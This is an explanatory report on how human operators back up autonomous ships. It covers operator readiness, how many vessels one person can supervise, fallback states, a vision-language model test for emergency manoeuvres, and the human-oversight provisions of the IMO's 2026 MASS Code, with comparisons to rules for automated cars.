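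Keeping some manoeuvres manual helps operators stay in practice as well as aware. In its SAFEMASS study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), the ship-certification company DNV GL advises designers to decide beforehand which functions belong to the operator. If the software is weak at port manoeuvres, for example, the operator should have that task from the start, with suitable screens and enough notice, instead of taking over only when something goes wrong. DNV GL also suggests that operators take manual control at scheduled intervals during normal sailing.

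An operator who docks one ship by hand in every shift would do so 42 times between one call for help and the next in the earlier example. This would maintain a feel for how the ship responds to its thrusters, but it would give little practice in judging whether a motorboat is about to turn, so some of the manual sailing would have to take place in traffic. An operator who is sailing one ship by hand can't properly watch the others, so DNV GL recommends planning voyages to avoid several port manoeuvres at once. The operator can also make mistakes during manual sailing that the software might not have made.

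### Readiness, rotation and rehearsal

An Operator Readiness Level indicates how quickly an operator can be expected to respond at a particular time. *Human Factors, autonomous ships and constrained coastal navigation*, a concept paper by Porathe, develops the idea from Porathe (2020). The automation would adapt its behaviour to the current level. In the notation used earlier, the level gives the ship a value for the operator's maximum response time, TMR, to compare with its own response deadline, TDL.

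Suppose the software can keep a ship safe for ten minutes after it detects a problem on the open ocean, but for only 40 seconds in a narrow fjord. An operator who needs one minute to take over can be a passive back-up on the ocean, but has to be an active one in the fjord, already at the controls. The control centre could raise the readiness level before the ship enters the fjord, or the ship could wait outside until someone is ready. Everyone would then know when the operator's role changed.

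A rota shows only how ready an operator should be, and someone listed as ready within one minute may be half asleep. DNV GL proposes a motion sensor like those on ships' bridges, which sound an alarm if the officer on watch is absent or asleep. The sensor would not detect an operator who is awake but not paying attention. Unannounced test calls would let the control centre replace assumed response times with measured ones.

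Porathe would also use the levels to vary each shift, mixing port entrances and busy waters with ocean passages. This should help with boredom, but every change gives a ship to somebody who has not been following it. The process operators Bainbridge describes came in 15 to 30 minutes early for this reason. If operators swap ships every two hours with a 15-minute overlap, the centre needs 12.5% more staff time. Swapping every four hours halves the extra staff time but keeps people on a dull watch for longer.

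Simulators can let operators practise handling events that are rare in normal work. In the earlier example, an operator met a possible collision about once in 417 shifts. Two practice sessions a month with three staged failures each would provide about 125 cases over the same period. Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, so most of the practice should cover these. DNV GL adds that operators should learn when to expect the software to misidentify an object. Trainees will look for a failure if they know every session contains one, so some sessions should have none, and some failures should occur without an alarm.

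### When the person drives and the machine backs up

All these arrangements leave the machine in charge and are meant to keep the person ready. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested the reverse in a car simulator. The person drives, and the automation takes over only when an eye tracker detects that the driver has looked away for too long.

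Ninety-one university students each drove for about two minutes and 45 seconds. They also did a memory task on a laptop beside the screen, repeating the last number it had shown. A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle after about two. When the automation was driving, the researchers had it head straight for both obstacles without warning. This left the students about five seconds to respond to the tree and two to respond to the motorcycle.

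The researchers randomly assigned the students to seven groups. Two groups supervised the automation, one with a hand on the wheel and one with hands off, and a third drove without any automation. The other four drove with the automation as their back-up. When it took over, it steered to the middle of the lane and slowed the car. In two of these groups, it took over whenever the driver looked away for three seconds. In the other two, it did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. One group in each pair could see on the dashboard whether the back-up was active, and the other could not. The term "invisible interfaces" in the paper's title refers to this display choice.

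| | Supervising, hands off | Supervising, hand on wheel | Driving manually | Driving with machine back-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time classed as visually distracted | 76% | 74% | 53% | 54% |
| No response to the tree | 10 of 13 | 2 of 13 | – | – |
| No response to the motorcycle | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 | – | – |
| Collisions with either obstacle | – | – | 0 of 24 | 45 of 102 |

People who drove with a machine back-up looked away about as much as ordinary drivers and much less than those who supervised. This is good evidence that having the main task keeps people's eyes on the road, at least for a few minutes.

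The safety results are harder to interpret. Cabrall and colleagues blame 37 of the 45 collisions on the prototype. In 18 the system malfunctioned, and in 19 the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. They report that drivers failed to notice or try to avoid an obstacle in only 3% of encounters with the machine as back-up, while supervisors failed to respond in 31%. But the 31% comes from steering and braking records, and the 3% from an experimenter's impression of what the driver was doing. They also call the reduction in time spent off the road significant, from 7% in manual driving to 4% with the back-up, although their test gives p = 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

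When the back-up also required signs of danger before intervening, it controlled the car for 17% of the drive instead of 56%, and drivers did not leave the road significantly more often. Hiding its status had no measurable effect. A ship's operator would probably still be better off knowing who is in control, because unannounced changes of mode have caused trouble.

On a crewed ferry, the navigator could steer, with collision-avoidance software intervening only if danger was close and the navigator had not responded. The 19 drivers who could not regain control show why such software must hand back control at once. Eye tracking would also need different rules at sea, where a navigator who looks away from the window may be checking the radar. This arrangement maintains skill and awareness better than any of the tasks above, but it requires a navigator for every ship, because one person cannot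 steer six ships at once.

### How many ships can one person back up?

Suppose each of *n* ships needs its operator's attention for a share *p* of the time, independently of the others. The chance that two or more need it at the same moment is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two subtracted terms are the chance that no ship needs attention and the chance that exactly one does. For six ships that each need attention 5% of the time, this gives

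1 − 0.735 − 0.232 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3%.

| Ships | Time when two or more need attention | Minutes per eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 16 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 41 |

An overlap is harmless if one of the ships can wait. If the operator needs another four minutes with the first ship, the TMR for the second is four minutes longer than usual, and the second ship can wait only if its TDL exceeds this longer TMR.

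The figure that assumes ships need help independently is too low for most real fleets, because the same storm, holiday traffic or software fault can affect several ships together. Suppose the weather is bad 10% of the time, and each ship needs attention 32% of the time in bad weather and 2% in good weather. Each ship still needs attention 5% of the time on average, but the chance that two or more need it at once doubles to 6.7%. The chance that three or more do rises from 0.2% to 2.9%. During bad weather, two or more ships need the operator 62% of the time. A faulty update could be worse, because all six ships might need help at once.

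A company could reduce the overlap by giving each operator ships in different waters and updating the ships' software on different days. But this would increase the carryover risk that Man and Persson's interviewees described.

Operators still supervise only a few vessels at once. Participants in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* did worse with three vessels than with one. Massterly, which runs the control centre for *Yara Birkeland*, has added vessels gradually. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that its project gained approval to operate one ship from shore in July 2025 and two per operator that October, and has since supervised three at once. Crew Mirror's *Massterly Achieves Simultaneous Supervision of Three Ships from Shore* mentions that a captain and a navigator monitored the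 trial aboard one of the ships. In Japan, Murai's *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (2026) describes an experiment in which a captain monitors recorded voyages of four vessels while sensors track eye movements and heart activity.

A successful trial with three ships shows that supervising three is possible under the trial's conditions, but it is weak evidence that operators could cope if all three needed help at once. DNV GL studied a centre where two operators, one for navigation and one for engines, together supervised three ships. It concluded that they could directly control only one ship at a time. Porathe and DNV GL both argue that the permitted number of ships should depend on traffic, weather and workload, which seems more sensible than setting a fixed number in the rota.

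### Who works beside the operator?

Many plans for control centres involve small teams. One company that Man and Persson visited envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six ships. In DNV GL's two-person centre, when one operator takes a lunch break, the other has to watch both the navigation and the engines. DNV GL therefore recommends teaching each operator the essentials of the other's job and keeping an off-duty operator on call nearby. The on-call operator would be a passive back-up and would need a briefing before they could help much.

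*Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes two exercises on *Estelle*, an automated passenger ferry in Stockholm, that tested how people divide the work in an emergency. The ferry carries up to 24 passengers and normally has one operator aboard. A life vest represented someone who had fallen into the water. An operator working alone had to steer from the bridge and then walk out on deck with the rescue equipment. By then the vest had drifted away, and the operator had to go back and start again.

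In another drill, a second person steered from the bridge with the windows covered, to imitate a control centre ashore. The operator on deck could stay at the rescue gate and call out the vest's direction and distance. But the operator sometimes lost sight of the vest while preparing the equipment, and the person steering had trouble finding it on the cameras. With two people, the operator no longer had to walk back and forth, but the rescue depended on constant communication between them. There was only one such drill, and the "remote" operator could still feel the ferry move, so steering from a real control centre might work less well.

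In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) ran a ferry as if it had no crew. One operator dealt with a person overboard, a battery fire, an evacuation and a loss of control. Three firefighters carried out the rescue, and three researchers played the passengers. The operator felt calmer than in drills aboard, but said that at the busiest moments the ferry, radio, rescuers and passengers were "too many external links". Recorded first messages to passengers could remove some of this load. The operator also suggested a separate safety centre to answer passengers' general questions for many ferries.

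The firefighters normally rely on a ship's crew for directions, and said some of them might not be comfortable using an unfamiliar computer screen. In the exercise, the operator kept the captain's role after the firefighters boarded, but responsibility for each passenger passed to the rescuers when that passenger stepped onto the rescue boat. Costa and colleagues want such divisions of responsibility written into policy. Because they had only one exercise, in good weather, they could identify points of confusion but not estimate how often these would occur.

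The Dutch research institute MARIN compared two forms of organisation: a specialised team spread over several locations with remote support, and a smaller team in one place. Twelve naval professionals ran a simulated frigate and four uncrewed vessels through the same events under each form. Keeping the events the same makes it easier to see the effect of the organisation, and this method would suit control centres too.

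The mix of skills operators need is also unsettled. Gamers steered the small ferry in the simulator as well as navigators did, but steering is only part of the job. Man and Persson's participants said operators also need electrical and digital knowledge, and the ability to find faults remotely and divide their attention between vessels. They also pointed to the lack of training standards for control centres. EMSA's *CMOROC Final Report* (2023) predicts that operators will need different competences from those of today's seafarers.

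The British *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* has separate requirements for people who operate vessels and those who manage the centre. Operators can show competence through approved simulator or practical training, among other methods. A presentation published by JSTRA, a Japanese ship-technology association, describes a simulated control centre built between 2023 and 2025. Japan had no remote operators in service to learn from, so the centre was built to work out what they would need to know about avoiding collisions.

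### Could the extra work make things worse?

Tasks invented to keep people busy may become routines that they perform without thinking. The hourly position plots on the *Royal Majesty*, for example, could only agree with the GPS receiver. A check is more likely to be useful if its result can differ from the system's. Operators could, for instance, estimate the ship's stopping distance before the screen shows it. If an operator estimated 40 metres for the ferry with the low battery and the actual distance was 80, the difference would prompt an investigation. Nobody has yet shown that operators would keep making careful estimates after a year of correct ones.

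Extra work can also cause the overload it is supposed to prevent. If it doubles the attention each of six ships needs from 5% to 10% of the time, and the ships need attention independently, the share of time when at least two need it at once rises from 3.3% to 11.4%, or 55 minutes per shift. Operators can postpone route reviews and log entries, so these need not count towards this figure. They cannot postpone docking, so a centre that wants more manual docking may need to give each operator fewer ships.

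Active operators may intervene too often. Suppose the software plans 1,000 avoidance manoeuvres, of which five are dangerous. An operator stops four of the five, but also interrupts about 50 (5%) of the safe ones. If one in ten of those interruptions creates a new danger, the operator has removed four dangers and added about five. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) calls oversight "an active managerial role" and reports from earlier research that skilled operators are better at delaying unnecessary interventions. Training should therefore include cases in which the right decision is to leave the software alone, and assessors should count needless interventions as well as missed ones.

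The last objection is cost. A control-centre company told Man and Persson that its business model depended largely on reducing crews, who account for 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes. If a ferry has a crew of three who together account for 55% of its operating costs, each accounts for about 18%. Replacing them with one equally paid operator ashore saves about 37%, before the cost of the control centre. If that operator covers three such ferries, the saving is about 49%. Giving each ferry its own operator therefore reduces the saving by about a quarter.

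If manning rules require one of the three to stay aboard, the saving with one operator per ferry falls to about 18%. On a ferry like *Estelle*, which already has only one person aboard, one operator ashore per ferry would save nothing.

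## When can the machine be its own back-up, and what do the rules still ask of people?

Assigning an operator to every ship is expensive, but an operator responsible for six ships may know little about any of them. A ship that could always reach safety by itself would avoid that choice. The operator ashore could do other work until called, and a slow response would delay the cargo without endangering anyone.

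This is the strongest argument for passive back-up, and it depends on four conditions. The ship has to detect every situation it cannot handle, reach an acceptably safe state without help, and stay there until somebody responds, and that person has to be able to restart the voyage. If all four conditions hold, nobody needs to follow the voyage for safety. The argument is also consistent with the evidence about human attention. In Tempe, Volvo's automatic braking would probably have done more to protect the pedestrian than the operator did.

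Rødseth and Wennersberg accept that a fully autonomous ship is in one way a simpler idea than a partly autonomous one, because it does not have to interact with operators, but they think such ships are unlikely. Somebody has to give the ship its task and may change it during the voyage. Owners will not want to leave such a valuable asset unsupervised, and a ship in a fallback state will probably need people to restore or salvage it. If a company is already paying for a control centre, leaving the hardest situations to its staff usually costs less than developing software for all of them. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they do not show that someone has to watch the ship.

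### Cars with nobody ready to drive

Waymo has tried this on public roads with robotaxis that carry passengers without a driver. The company says its remote staff respond when the software requests help with something uncertain, such as which lane is open, while the software keeps control of the driving. The staff act only on request, so they are passive back-ups, and the cars do not depend on them to avoid a crash.

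Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence that a vehicle can be safe with nobody ready to take the wheel. But because the comparison is with ordinary drivers, it cannot show whether an attentive supervisor would have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

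Waymo's driverless cars did worse on California's freeways, where several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its injury figures.

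A car that drives into a closed road has either missed the closure or misunderstood it. Unless the car asks for help, staff who only respond to requests have no reason to check on it. Freeways also make the fallback harder, because a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash.

### Software with built-in limits

Ørnulf Jan Rødseth described a way for ships to deal with unrecognised limits in a paper in *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Lee and Rødseth, 2018). Under "constrained autonomy", engineers give the software explicit limits, such as a minimum visibility or a maximum amount of traffic. The software checks these limits continuously and alerts the operator before the ship exceeds them. If nobody responds within a fixed time, the ship enters a fallback state by itself.

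The limits have to satisfy the earlier condition, TDL > TMR, in every situation where the software might hand over control. Suppose a ship at ten knots needs 300 metres to stop, and its operator may take 60 seconds to respond. The ship covers about 310 metres in that time, so its sensors have to detect an obstacle 610 metres away. If fog cuts their range to 500 metres, the operator has only 39 seconds and the ship is outside its limits. Slowing to five knots would bring it back within them. At half the speed, the ship needs about a quarter of the distance to stop, 75 metres, and covers 155 metres in a minute, so a range of 230 metres would be enough.

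The condition also applies to a crewed ship whose bridge is empty at night. If the officer needs 20 minutes to respond and two ships are approaching each other at a combined speed of 30 knots, the software has to recognise the danger when they are ten nautical miles apart. Rødseth and Wennersberg think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with good long-range radar.

Constrained autonomy should also make testing easier. Traffic, weather and geography combine in more ways than anyone can test, and engineers cannot work out in advance where deep-learning software will stop being reliable. Imposing limits leaves them fewer conditions to test, and the operator handles the rarest cases. Bainbridge warned about this arrangement, in which the strangest situations fall to a person who has been waiting.

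Rødseth's 2018 paper suggests that enough warning should reduce problems such as lost situation awareness, but he notes that he and his team had not studied this. He was also unsure how easy it would be to define the limits. Visibility and traffic density are measurable, but the software that mistook a motorboat for a buoy could have made that mistake in clear weather with one boat in sight, when it would have been within every limit and so would not have called anyone.

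### Where can a ship stop?

A car that pulls over stays where it is, but a ship that stops its engines drifts. Drifting at two knots, a ship 100 nautical miles from land has about 50 hours before it reaches the shore, while a ship one nautical mile from the rocks has half an hour.

Porathe writes that a ship in mid-ocean may be able to stop for hours in calm weather without getting in anyone's way, but in a busy lane of the English Channel a stopped ship is an obstacle to the ships behind it. If an officer on a ship approaching at 18 knots recognises the problem at three nautical miles, they have ten minutes to steer around it, perhaps with other ships on both sides.

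For this reason, according to Rødseth's paper, nobody can define a state that is completely safe for a ship in all circumstances. The paper describes two levels of fallback. In the first, some systems still work and the ship may recover, but it may only be able to stay in that state for a limited time. The second is a last resort, such as dropping anchor or shutting down propulsion, which the ship should be able to maintain until help arrives. Car engineers usually use the term "minimal risk condition". Rødseth and Wennersberg avoid it because a fallback state only has to keep the risk tolerable, and another state might be safer.

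The right fallback therefore changes along the route, as these examples show.

| Place | Possible fallback state | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | Stop and drift | Light traffic and moderate waves |
| Busy traffic lane | Continue slowly, warn other ships and leave the lane | Working steering and sensors |
| Shallow coastal water | Anchor | A suitable seabed and room to swing |
| Harbour | Hold position with thrusters | Electrical power and an accurate position |

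A ship that loses its steering in the traffic lane cannot leave the lane, and an operator ashore cannot steer it out with the same rudder. The ship then needs a tug. A person following the voyage could have helped only earlier, for example by noticing that the rudder was responding slowly and keeping the ship out of the lane.

### Letting a vision-language model choose

Stopping can also be wrong for reasons that can't be worked out from distances and speeds. Holding position next to a burning boat is dangerous, and so is moving off past a flag that marks divers below. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, could choose a short manoeuvre while a person takes over.

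The system starts after an alert. It takes one image from the vessel's camera, identifies the water in it and draws up to 15 short, numbered paths across the water. The model picks a path or chooses to hold position, and gives a brief reason. It is instructed to hold position when uncertain. The vessel then follows the path slowly, without changing the voyage plan, and the operator can take control with a joystick at any time.

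The researchers used 40 harbour scenes: ten with a diver's flag, ten with a person in the water, ten with a fire and ten with a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people judged each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it.

| Method | Acceptable choices | Choices among people's favourites | Time to choose |
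|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | Almost none |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | Almost none |

The best model beat the simple rules, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 52% to 80% for the model and from 31% to 60% for holding position. The researchers also chose the best model from about 20 models and settings using the same 40 scenes, which probably inflates its score. Even with that advantage, it chose a manoeuvre that people did not accept in about 13 of the scenes.

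The models had the most trouble with small objects. When they described the scenes, 64% of their answers about diver's flags fell in the worst quarter of all answers, compared with about 1% of those about fires. They sometimes mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy. An operator who had been watching the camera might have caught the mistake, but one who had just sat down would see the model's wrong explanation.

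In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the best model's chosen paths took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after one minute, while keeping the original course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The researchers then tested the whole sequence on the water five times near a diver's flag. The vessel started its manoeuvre, and the operator ashore took over and brought it to the dock. But someone triggered each alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, during which a ship at ten knots would travel about 150 metres. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be faster and better at recognising flags.

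A system like this could let a ship look after itself for longer, which would make passive back-up safer. But it starts only after an alert. Christensen and colleagues ran a small check of an automatic alert and left a full test of its misses and false alarms for later.

### What the MASS Code expects of the ship

Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a ship needs both its own fallback and a person who can take over. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 for cargo ships, so it doesn't cover the passenger ferries in the earlier examples.

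The Code separates a problem with one function from a problem with the whole ship. The examples below are invented.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its operational envelope | The software steers in clear weather |
| Degraded state | One function has left its design domain, but the ship can still operate within its envelope | A camera fails, and the ship slows down and relies on radar |
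| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a predefined state | The radar fails too, and the ship anchors |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | The anchor does not hold, and the ship drifts towards the shore |

If the ship goes beyond its fallback states, the company has to activate a contingency plan.

Each automated function should be able to detect whether it is inside its design domain. The operator should get an alert when a critical system is about to leave its domain, or when the ship cannot enter a fallback state. This approach is close to constrained autonomy, but it has no formula for how early the alert must come. Designers have to define in advance how the ship enters and leaves each fallback state, and make sure the procedure can be tested. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more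 than one independent fallback state available at any time.

The Code also calls for independent mitigation layers, meaning separate protections that do not fail together, with more of them where the risk is higher. Suppose a ship gets into trouble once in 200 hours, its automatic fallback fails in 1% of those cases, and the operator fails to rescue the ship in 10% of the cases that remain. If the two layers are independent, both fail once in

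200 / (0.01 × 0.10) = 200,000 hours.

Now suppose that one in ten fallback failures comes from a blocked camera that the operator also depends on, so the operator always fails in those cases. The operator's failure rate after a failed fallback rises from 10% to 19%, and the interval drops to about 105,000 hours. A second layer that uses the same camera as the first therefore adds much less protection than it appears to on a diagram.

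The Code's definition of a systemic failure includes unforeseen interactions, and it lists STPA among the methods companies can use. One provision would have the navigation system coordinate with other systems to prevent conflicting commands. This might cover a power manager that disconnects a battery when the navigation system needs it, but it might miss one that only limits thrust, because no two commands conflict in that case.

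If the radio link fails, the operator cannot help. Under the Code, the connection should survive any single failure, and the ship should enter a fallback state where necessary if the connection becomes too poor. The engines and electrical systems have to support that state without contact with the shore. While the link is down, an uncrewed ship has to be its own back-up, whatever role its operator normally has.

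### What the Code expects of people

Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, in every mode of operation, and who has the means to intervene. The master may work from the onshore control centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Each should have enough time to become familiar with the ship and the situation before taking command. The chapter on manning does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for.

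Operators need qualifications at least equal to those under the international convention on training and watchkeeping for seafarers, plus training in remote operation. The gamers in the ferry experiment would not meet these requirements.

A control centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The certificate comes with a record of the centre's restrictions and the quality of its radio links. Each ship also needs its own minimum safe manning document for the centre, which lists the required staff. A centre with six ships from three countries would have six of these documents and a master plan for watchkeeping that all three governments approve.

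The separate documents make it harder to add ships without anyone asking who will look after them. They do not specify whether one operator can count towards the staffing of all six ships. The master plan has to make that clear, and governments may reach different answers.

If a centre approved to control one ship adds a second, the Code says it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval. This is weak wording for a change that can lengthen the operator's TMR for both ships. Recalculating response times would be a sensible minimum, because the first approval may have assumed that the operator had nothing else to do.

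Emergencies are another reason to look at the whole centre. Dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of a ship until an emergency is over, and operators should be able to pass alerts from selected ships to another workstation. If one of an operator's six ships had an emergency, the operator would therefore need a colleague who could take the other five. The Code also classifies abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship as alarms, which would cover storms and shared software faults.

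### Active or passive?

Some of the provisions on human supervision would suit a passive back-up, and others would be hard for one to meet.

| Provision | Would a passive back-up be enough? |
|---|---|
| "Ample time" and enough information to gain situation awareness | Yes, if the alert comes early enough |
| A simple, independent control for overriding the navigation system immediately | Yes, although having the control does not mean knowing when to use it |
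| The master's approval of the voyage plan and any changes | Partly, because this requires work on the plan but no watching between changes |
| Operators who can supervise the system and check its decisions, as appropriate | Only if the government accepts occasional checks |
| Operators who are always "able and prepared" to take over | Doubtful, if they are busy with unrelated work |
| An appropriate and effective watch | Probably not |
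| Watch duties designed to maintain attentiveness | No |

Together, these provisions favour active back-up. An operator who keeps watch, has duties that maintain attention and is always prepared to take over cannot spend the whole crossing on paperwork. One reason, given in the Code's section on human oversight, is that operation without any human interaction "has limitations".

But the wording leaves governments a lot of room for interpretation. A company could argue that its operator is always prepared because the software guarantees one minute's warning and the operator needs only 40 seconds. It could also call hourly checks a watch. The Code sets no length for "ample time" and no test of whether an operator knows what the ship is doing. Governments are allowed, but not required, to apply the existing watchkeeping standards to control centres.

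Passive back-up could reasonably be accepted for particular functions and stretches of water if the company can prove that the warning will come in time, but it should not be the default for a whole voyage. The Code's structure supports this reading, because a ship may change its mode of operation between phases of a voyage, and the company must describe who supervises each function in each mode.

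### Rules for cars

Some rules for automated driving are more exact about the person who waits to take over. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision. If such a car prompts the driver to take over and the driver does not respond, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a minimum-risk manoeuvre, though it can start sooner after a severe failure. The design therefore includes the driver as a passive back-up, with the automated manoeuvre as a fallback.

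Inspectors can test a figure of ten seconds, unlike "ample time". Ten seconds may still be too short for a driver to understand the traffic, since some of the distracted drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' experiment took longer than that to check their mirrors.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a vehicle with no driver to reach a minimal-risk condition by itself. A "technical supervisor" elsewhere can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The supervisor responds to signals from the vehicle and does not have to watch it continuously. The MASS Code requires more of its operators, which makes sense because it is much harder for a ship to find a safe place to stop.

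### A voluntary code until at least 2032

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to the timetable the IMO (2026) published after adopting it, work on a binding version will take place in 2028. The Maritime Safety Committee expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship-certification company, gives 2032 as the earliest possible date. In the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations call the timetable unrealistic and suggest 2036.

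Many in the industry seem to expect people to stay involved. Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, another ship-certification company, writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention is moving from fully uncrewed ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

The IMO plans to learn from the voluntary Code during an "experience-building phase". In May the committee ran out of time to discuss how this phase should work. Its next session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so as of 5 December it had not decided. Delegates are due to draw up a framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository.

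The committee will also wait until the same phase to consider Saudi Arabia's proposal to include human-automation interaction in the Code. The choice between active and passive back-up therefore remains largely open. If delegates agree on a framework in December, there will be about a year to collect experience before work on the binding code is due to begin. DNV points out that the IMO does not have to finish the phase before adopting that code, so it could adopt binding rules before it has good evidence.

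The usefulness of that evidence will depend on the reporting template. A count of accidents and fallbacks would show little about the operator's role, so to compare active and passive back-up, companies would also have to report what the operator was doing before each alert, how long the takeover took and how often operators stepped in without an alert.
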